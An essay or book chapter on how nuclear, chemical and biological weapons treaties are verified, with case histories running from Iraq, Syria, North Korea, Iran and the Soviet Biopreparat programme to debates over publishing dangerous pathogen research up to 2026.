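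The agency promises to protect the commercial and industrial secrets its inspectors learn, and it may publish very little about a country without that country's consent. There is good reason for this secrecy. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company and used them to start Pakistan's enrichment programme. An inspector in an enrichment plant sees similar equipment, and few governments would admit inspectors if the details might be published. So safeguards are a form of restricted disclosure. Even the agency's full yearly account of its findings, such as *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019), is marked "Restricted Distribution" and goes to governments.

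Citizens therefore have to trust a judgement they mostly cannot check, and they often learn the details only when somebody leaks them. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) based its account of the agency's dispute with Iran on a confidential report to member states. Such leaks are useful to the public, but they also give an inspected government an argument for telling the agency less.

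### What a sample can find

Inspectors seldom have time to measure everything in a store. Suppose a country has declared 100 containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium. It needs five of them to make up a significant quantity, so it empties five and fills them with something else. Inspectors then pick 20 containers at random and measure what is inside. They miss the theft only if all five empty containers are among the 80 they leave alone. The chance of that is

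80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

so they find at least one with a probability of about 68%. If they wanted 95%, they would have to open 45 containers. A second visit with a fresh random sample of 20 would bring the total chance to about 90%, provided the country had not repaired the damage in between.

A more careful thief would take 80 grams from every container. Any container the inspectors sampled would then be short, but they would have to notice that it was only 5% light. They therefore check many items quickly to catch empty ones, and a few very precisely to detect small losses.

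If the plutonium is at an undeclared site, the inspectors won't find it even by opening all 100 declared containers.

Iraq showed how serious this gap was. It had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything wrong with the declared material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found a secret weapons programme with thousands of employees. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings inspectors had visited. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep inspectors away from lorries carrying off the programme's equipment.

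Iraq enriched uranium mainly by a method the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb. They later dropped it as inefficient and declassified much of the technology, and few people expected anyone to use it again.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make one bomb before anyone could react. Inspectors who came that November found the fuel still in place. The Gulf War stopped the project, but without the war, inspectors who came every six months might have arrived too late.

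### Looking for what nobody declared

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) found that the most significant changes in safeguards came after 1991. The agency could already demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but had never done so before Iraq. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places. A country that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and its trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site and want to see another building there. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory can test for specks of enriched uranium too small to see. Governments are still allowed to conceal commercial secrets during these visits.

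This raises the chance of finding a hidden plant above zero, but nobody can work out by how much. The calculation for the containers depended on knowing that there were 100 of them. The agency has no such total for hidden plants, so it has to judge whether everything it knows about a country is consistent, including satellite pictures, trade records and intelligence from other governments.

The IAEA is therefore cautious in its conclusions. In 2024, 182 states had agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Most of those 61 are probably hiding nothing, since the wider conclusion takes years of checking. But the countries most likely to cheat have the strongest reason to refuse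 an optional protocol, and better laboratories cannot fix that.

### Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

Chemicals are harder to control than uranium because so many ordinary businesses use them. One ingredient of mustard gas also goes into ballpoint ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everybody, including the great powers. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by how much legitimate use they have, as the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains. Governments must declare the plants that handle listed chemicals and some other plants that could be adapted to make weapons.

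By 2014 OPCW inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, and by August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative checks that a company's declaration is accurate. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. It can also ask inspectors to set their analytical instruments to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists. This lets the inspectors look for nerve agent without learning the recipe for a new pesticide.

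The convention's greatest success has been destroying stockpiles. Its members declared 72,304 tons of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them, with inspectors monitoring the work. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Members also declared 97 factories for making the weapons, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. Most of the governments involved had decided to give up their weapons. Inspection let each of them see that the others were doing the same, which is a different task from catching a government that lies.

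The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to catch members that lie about their programmes. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, at short notice, and the suspected member cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. On paper this solves the problem of undeclared sites, but the OPCW reported in October 2025 that no government had ever asked for a challenge inspection.

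In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and if the suspect cleans up before inspectors arrive, the inspection would seem to clear it. Some treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones also provide for an inspection when one member complains about another, but no member has used those provisions either, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025).

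### Syria

Syria joined the convention in the autumn of 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. An international mission removed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals for destruction. President Bashar al-Assad is unlikely to have given them up without the threat. But from 2014 OPCW staff listed gaps in his declaration, and the organisation could never confirm that it was complete.

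In 2017, sarin attacks hit the northern town of Ltamenah. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out, Assad's government had either kept some sarin or made more. In April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discussed the case for finally using the challenge inspection procedure, but nobody used it.

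The inspectors had failed to find the hidden stocks, but they knew that Syria's declaration was unreliable, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW soon found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let its own staff identify perpetrators in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights as a member, including its vote. The organisation could do little more. American, British and French air strikes in April 2018 may have had more effect, since documented attacks became rare afterwards. But Assad had also just retaken the suburbs of Damascus, so he had less use for the weapons.

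Inspectors made the most progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them in, and Syrian weapons experts talked to them. In May 2026 the inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By then Syria had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the find (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). The OPCW had already restored Syria's rights.

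Inspections are slow even when the host government is willing. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations as still open in March 2026, and more than 100 places that inspectors might need to visit. In August 2025, former weapons experts reported 75 suspicious cylinders at a military base near Aleppo to the OPCW. The area was not safe enough to visit until January 2026. When the team arrived, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had been taken to a scrapyard in December and destroyed. The OPCW reported this to all its member governments, as a 2013 decision required.

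Its staff have less freedom elsewhere. They found a riot control agent, which the convention bans in warfare, in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, but members have not given them the power to say who used it. The director-general also told members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative on reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war.

### North Korea and Iran after detection

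North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite pictures also showed two sites where it seemed to be hiding the resulting waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

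The inspectors had discovered the deception in less than a year. Responding to it was harder, because North Korea could shell the South Korean capital and China opposed sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Detection had therefore helped bring about a freeze, which inspectors monitored for eight years. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the treaty.

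Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea claimed it needed to give only one day's notice, because it had suspended its first withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, by which time the country had a bomb to bargain with. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency remains ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested".

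Inspectors were late to find Iran's hidden plants but followed its programme closely afterwards. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and more intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although the IAEA still reported that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits one by one, and from 2021 it also reduced inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Solomon (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in.

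The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the agency lost track of what those plants had produced. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that level it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and Iran had not said where it was.

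Some inspections resumed, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had been to many of the undamaged sites. But the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which is among the lesser concerns because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%. Shortly before the first attack, Iran told inspectors about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and they have still never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

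The four Western governments maintain that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping the location of its uranium uncertain, but it also has reason to fear that whatever it tells inspectors could help someone choose targets, a problem Coe and Vaynman described in general terms. The Associated Press reported that when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency to stress the confidentiality of its work.

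The attacks may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years, which neither sanctions nor resolutions had done. Whether they made a bomb less likely depends largely on the missing 440.9 kg of enriched uranium, which inspectors could have accounted for. The IAEA has proposed "technical and gradual measures" to let them back in. Iran says it will resume full cooperation once conditions permit, and that they do not while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites.

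## 1969 to 2026: a ban on biological weapons without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The American army had been developing them since the Second World War. Nixon ordered it to destroy its stocks and limit research to defence, such as work on vaccines. Three months later he extended the order to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

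The United States could deter a germ attack with its nuclear weapons, and many officials doubted that germs were much use in battle, since they act slowly and depend on the weather. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, worried more that American research would help other countries. Few could afford nuclear weapons, but biological weapons might one day give small countries a cheap way to threaten large cities, and the army was helping to show that such weapons worked. Nixon also had political reasons to give up biological weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and other governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

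### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. By September 2025 it had 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to make weapons or equipment designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

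Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. The negotiators needed it because a laboratory cannot test an anthrax vaccine without anthrax, and a factory that grows bacteria for medicines could also grow them for weapons. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the rule covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, whereas a list from 1972 would have missed whatever genetic engineering later made possible. The disadvantage is that a freezer full of anthrax does not prove a violation, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

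The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the American government did not insist on them because it had already decided that the weapons were not worth having. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The first formal complaint to the Council came only in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

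The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) calls the convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". That fairly describes its institutions and procedures, but biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared in the 1970s, and the convention is probably part of the reason.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians along with the United States and Britain, expanded its biological weapons work at about the time it joined. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medicines. Some of its institutes did make medicines, but its main purpose was to apply modern biology to weapons for the armed forces. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

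Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the FBI was contradicting what the president had announced in public, though it is hard to say how much difference this made.

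In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. Anthrax did occur among livestock in the region, and when Soviet doctors presented the explanation to American scientists in 1988, several of them, including Meselson, found it plausible.

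The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been before they fell ill. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology compound. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, the day the spores must have escaped.

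All of this evidence came from outside the compound. A team of doctors with the right to interview families and examine samples could probably have collected it within weeks of the accident.

Western governments learned what Biopreparat was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him at home. In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors saw a steel chamber that looked suitable for testing explosive devices. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, which his superiors then denied. The visitors left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts had offered a peaceful explanation for nearly everything.

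A Soviet team that included Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, toured four American sites in December 1991. He later said he could see that the American programme had ended long before, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report concluding the opposite. He left for the United States in 1992 and, under the name Ken Alibek, became the best-known witness to the Soviet programme.

Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was president of Russia by 1992. Early that year he admitted that the country had broken the treaty, and in April he banned the work that violated it. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had conceded that military research caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, first to civilian sites and then to military ones. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994,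 but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) describes Russia and North Korea as "known" to have offensive programmes today. Russia denies having one, and no international inspector has been able to check the paper's claim.

### What inspectors could have found

Biopreparat had dozens of large sites. Inspectors who visited them regularly from 1975 would have found guarded institutes with more capacity than their output of medicines could explain. That would have been grounds for suspicion, though the 1991 visits suggest it would not have been proof. Pasechnik had also told the 1991 visitors where to go and what to look for.

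Iraq is a better test, because UN inspectors had sweeping rights there after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq said its Al Hakam factory made animal feed, and the inspectors visited repeatedly but could not disprove this for about four years. Then they discovered that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and Iraqi officials could not account for it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it also admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with them. The inspectors had the factory's buildings destroyed in 1996. They had uncovered the program through trade records, persistent questions and finally a defector, after visits to the factory had failed to expose it.

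A small laboratory would be much harder to find. In a project called Bacchus, which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001, the Pentagon built a small germ plant from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do so unnoticed. The project used harmless bacteria, and the purchases apparently attracted no attention.

### Voluntary declarations

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange yearly reports, which they call confidence-building measures. The first reports came in 1987, and in 1991 members widened the list of topics. The reports now cover high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes.

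By December 2025, 117 countries had sent a report for that year, according to CBW Events (2025). The number set a record for the sixth year in a row, but almost two in five members had still not reported. Guthrie (2025), who has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades, writes that governments disagree about whether they are obliged to report. Bhutan told other members that the main obstacle for small countries is a lack of staff, and the treaty's secretariat now encourages countries new to reporting to fill in one part at a time. Some governments let only other members read their reports.

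Nobody verifies the reports. The Soviet Union took part from the first year, when Biopreparat was close to its peak, but did not mention it. Russia's 1992 report acknowledged a past offensive programme but gave few details. Still, other governments can compare a written declaration with the next one and with what defectors tell them.

### The protocol of 2001

After the Soviet revelations, members asked government experts whether compliance with the treaty could be verified. In September 1993 the experts listed 21 possible measures, some involving visits, and concluded that some of them would help. Guthrie notes that governments have not thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since.

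Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and went slowly. In the negotiators' 1997 text, even the word "verification" was in square brackets, which marked wording that some diplomats had not accepted (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had put together a compromise of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and many of their vaccine factories. A new organisation would have made a limited number of visits to declared sites, some chosen at random, to encourage accurate declarations. It could also have investigated suspected violations at short notice.

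On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons or to increase confidence that members were complying. He also warned that visitors might learn American drug companies' secrets or discover which germs American defences could not stop. The United States also feared that other members would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

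Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) replied in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illusions*. Defenders of the protocol thought Washington was applying the wrong test. No inspection system catches every violator, but a cheating government that has to declare its sites and receive visitors must keep up a false story for years in front of people trained to question it. The protocol also let hosts limit what visitors saw, and American chemical companies were already accepting more intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other critics of the rejection complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the visits and then objected that they were weak.

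The American objection is strong where the violator needs only one small, hidden laboratory, but much weaker against a programme like Biopreparat, because the Soviet Union would have had to lie about dozens of large sites and prepare all of them for visitors. Secret defence work is also a reason to have inspections, since other countries may doubt that it is defensive. The newspaper article that revealed Bacchus described two other secret American projects, one to copy a Soviet germ bomb and another to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax. The government said all three were defensive, an assurance that American analysts would hardly have accepted from another country.

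The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not refused it. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks, told delegates in 2024 that governments had still been far apart on many fundamental points. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference had to adjourn for a year.

### Why uranium is easier to control

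In *Biotechnology and Biosecurity* (2008), Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain why nuclear controls are a poor model for biology. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on the limited number of plants that make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but biology has no equivalent set of sites to watch. Most of the dangerous pathogens exist in nature, ordinary laboratories worldwide have the equipment to work with them, and the relevant skills become cheaper to acquire and more common each year. Controls designed for a few governments with large factories will therefore miss many of the people who could do harm.

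The IAEA's method of balancing accounts does not work either, because living organisms multiply and die. A bacterium that divides every half hour could have about a million descendants after ten hours. Someone could take an invisible trace from a sealed collection without removing a tube, and the inventory would still be correct.

Nouri and Chyba wanted to supplement the treaty with measures including checks by companies that make DNA to order and better disease surveillance. National rules on research can reach a careless or malicious scientist whom a treaty between states would miss. They are less helpful when the government itself breaks the rules, as the Soviet government did.

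### The working group in December 2026

Members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message that day to agree on a final report by the end of the week. Members would then consider the report at their review conference in 2027.

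The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed another working group to develop verification measures, rather than creating an inspectorate. The new group would meet for perhaps 20 days a year. It would discuss visits, compulsory declarations, investigations of suspected violations and a possible new agency, and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft also proposed one new body to advise on science and another to help countries use biology peacefully, and it would increase the treaty's secretariat from four people to seven. The secretariat estimated that the verification talks would cost about $600,000 a year. That is nearly a third of the convention's budget, which implies a total of only about $2 million.

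By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group decides by consensus, so a single government can block the report, and the agreed paragraphs bind no one until all members accept the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement.

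Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections. Both resist giving more power to the annual meetings of members, and Iran wants the text to stress the treaty's promise of access to peaceful technology. Importing countries have long wanted to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse. Some delegations want a verification system to cover the promise of access too. The United States wanted verification limited to the ban and the duty to destroy old stocks, and in August it questioned the reference to legally binding measures. Other governments replied that effective verification systems are never voluntary.

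The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* noted that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of opposition, but that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

On 21 August the Netherlands found a compromise on part of the agenda for the verification talks. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates accepted three topics taken from the treaty's ban: prohibited activities, germs and toxins and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them.

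Delegates broadly agree that verification would begin with each country declaring its laboratories, production plants and perhaps its pathogen collections. Analysts could then compare the declaration with scientific papers, satellite images and trade records. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could do much of this comparison across languages and point out gaps without anyone visiting the country. Inspectors could visit plants to check whether their size, staff and purchases fit their stated purpose. They could also investigate suspicious outbreaks, and the Sverdlovsk evidence suggests that these investigations would have the best chance of producing a clear answer. A small undeclared laboratory would probably go undetected unless somebody reported it.

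False alarms would be a problem even at declared sites. Suppose there are 1,000 declared sites, two of which hide weapons work, and inspectors correctly suspect a guilty site 90% of the time but wrongly suspect an innocent one 5% of the time. On average they would suspect about 52 sites, of which 50 would be innocent, so the chance that any one suspected site is guilty would be only about 3.5%. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about four sites under suspicion and raise the chance of guilt to about 39%. But the second check has to produce new evidence, as the import records did in Iraq, because a good cover story will fool inspectors again if they only repeat their questions.

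## 1974 to 2026: rules on dangerous pathogen research and its publication

The Biological Weapons Convention allows peaceful research, even on the deadliest germs. Biologists themselves wrote the first rules for risky experiments. By 1973 a group in California had joined DNA from different organisms and induced bacteria to copy it, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got into a person.

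In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The letter had two advantages over Leo Szilard's failed request for secrecy in 1939. Berg's group included the inventors of the technique, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. They also asked colleagues to delay experiments rather than hide results, so a laboratory that complied did not have to withhold a discovery while a rival published it.

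About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants kept a few experiments on hold, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

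The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The conference therefore dealt with accidents by well-meaning scientists, but not with deliberate harm. Soviet biologists attended at about the time their government was setting up Biopreparat.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. NIH-funded laboratories had to follow them, while companies did so voluntarily. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. Some of the scientists involved, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think they had frightened the public needlessly.

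### Mousepox and the 1918 virus

In the late 1990s researchers in Canberra were trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, which eat Australian grain. They instead produced a strain of mousepox that killed naturally resistant mice and many vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but smallpox is a close relative. The team consulted Australian officials and published the results in early 2001, arguing that other scientists needed the warning.

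In Bostrom's terms this was mostly an idea hazard. A competent virologist who heard the result could have guessed much of the rest, so deleting details from the paper would have achieved little. A review before the experiment might have done more, if a reviewer had seen the danger that the researchers missed. In 2003 an American team reported that it had built a deadlier version to test treatments against it.

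The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 made American officials much more nervous about such papers. In 2003 a group of journal editors announced that they would sometimes change or refuse a paper on security grounds. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which approved the paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005.

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for giving up some lines of research, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor with great confidence in technology, usually disagreed about such matters. But in *The New York Times* on 17 October 2005, they jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. They called the genome in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought it worse in one respect than the design of an atomic bomb, because a builder would not need plutonium or enriched uranium. They wanted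 scientific bodies to agree on limits to such publications, and they called for a crash programme to develop defences against new viruses.

The researchers replied that the genome would help explain why the 1918 virus had been so deadly, and help health officials recognise a similar one. Much of the genome had already been published over the previous eight years. Existing antiviral drugs also seemed to work against the virus, and many people had some immunity from catching its descendants. Nobody is known to have misused the genome, but this is only weak evidence that Joy and Kurzweil were wrong. Very few people could have rebuilt a virus from its published sequence in 2005, and the work has since become cheaper and easier.

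### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. NIH-funded teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties are called gain-of-function research, though in this debate the term mostly means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

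In December 2011 the advisory board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never asked journals to withhold so much. The government would give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

Most of the board's members thought the general result was enough to alert health ministries, and the details would mainly help someone who wanted to copy the virus. Supporters of publication wanted laboratories tracking bird flu to have the list of genetic changes so they could spot them in wild viruses. Critics doubted this would help much, because countries sequenced few of their outbreaks and often reported the results late. Vaccine researchers wanted to know whether existing stocks would protect people. Fouchier had also described his main findings at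 a conference in Malta that September, so much of the idea was already public.

Restricting disclosure to approved researchers would have been a compromise, but nobody could work out how to do it. Someone had to decide which researchers in which countries qualified, and American law on public records and exports made a limited release awkward. Indonesia had supplied the strain that Fouchier started from, and governments that share samples expect to learn what scientists find in them. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

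The advisory board reviewed revised versions on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The new drafts made clear that, contrary to what many people had believed, Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials also briefed the members on the benefits for surveillance, and the government had just announced a new policy for reviewing such research. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the meeting's organisers had arranged it to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

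The Dutch government also required Fouchier to apply for an export licence, because it treated sending his manuscript abroad as an export of dual-use technology. He got the licence in April 2012, but went to court over whether a government could require one for a scientific paper. A lower court ruled against him, and an appeal court later set aside that ruling without deciding the question.

Influenza researchers had meanwhile stopped the work voluntarily. In January 2012 they announced a 60-day halt, but it lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that new American rules followed within weeks of the halt ending.

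By then many critics cared less about publication than about a laboratory accident, which secrecy would not prevent. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk. American records suggested about two infections of staff per thousand years of high-security laboratory work. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. For a single laboratory working for a year, that gives

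0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 to 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or very roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Since such a pandemic could kill anything from tens of millions of people to more than a billion, they arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier answered that the general record did not apply to his laboratory, where extra precautions made an escape vastly less likely, and that a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread among people. Even the low estimate is a terrible price for one year's results, so almost everything depends on whether Fouchier was right about his laboratory. The record of a single careful laboratory is too short to show that.

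### Few projects reach the reviewers

Accidents at government laboratories soon gave the critics more evidence. In the summer of 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let about half resume.

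In December 2017 NIH ended the pause and the health department introduced a new review system. A funding agency had to refer a project to a committee in the department if it expected the work to create or strengthen a potential pandemic pathogen. By 2023 the committee had examined only three projects. The definition covered only germs likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent, and it exempted vaccine development and surveillance. The agency that wanted to fund the work also decided whether to refer it. NIH did not refer a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because scientists had not shown that those particular viruses could infect people.

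The government did not announce its first two approvals, both for influenza projects. Journalists reported them in 2019. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* describes critics who wanted to know how officials reached such decisions. Lipsitch was one of the scientists pressing for stricter rules.

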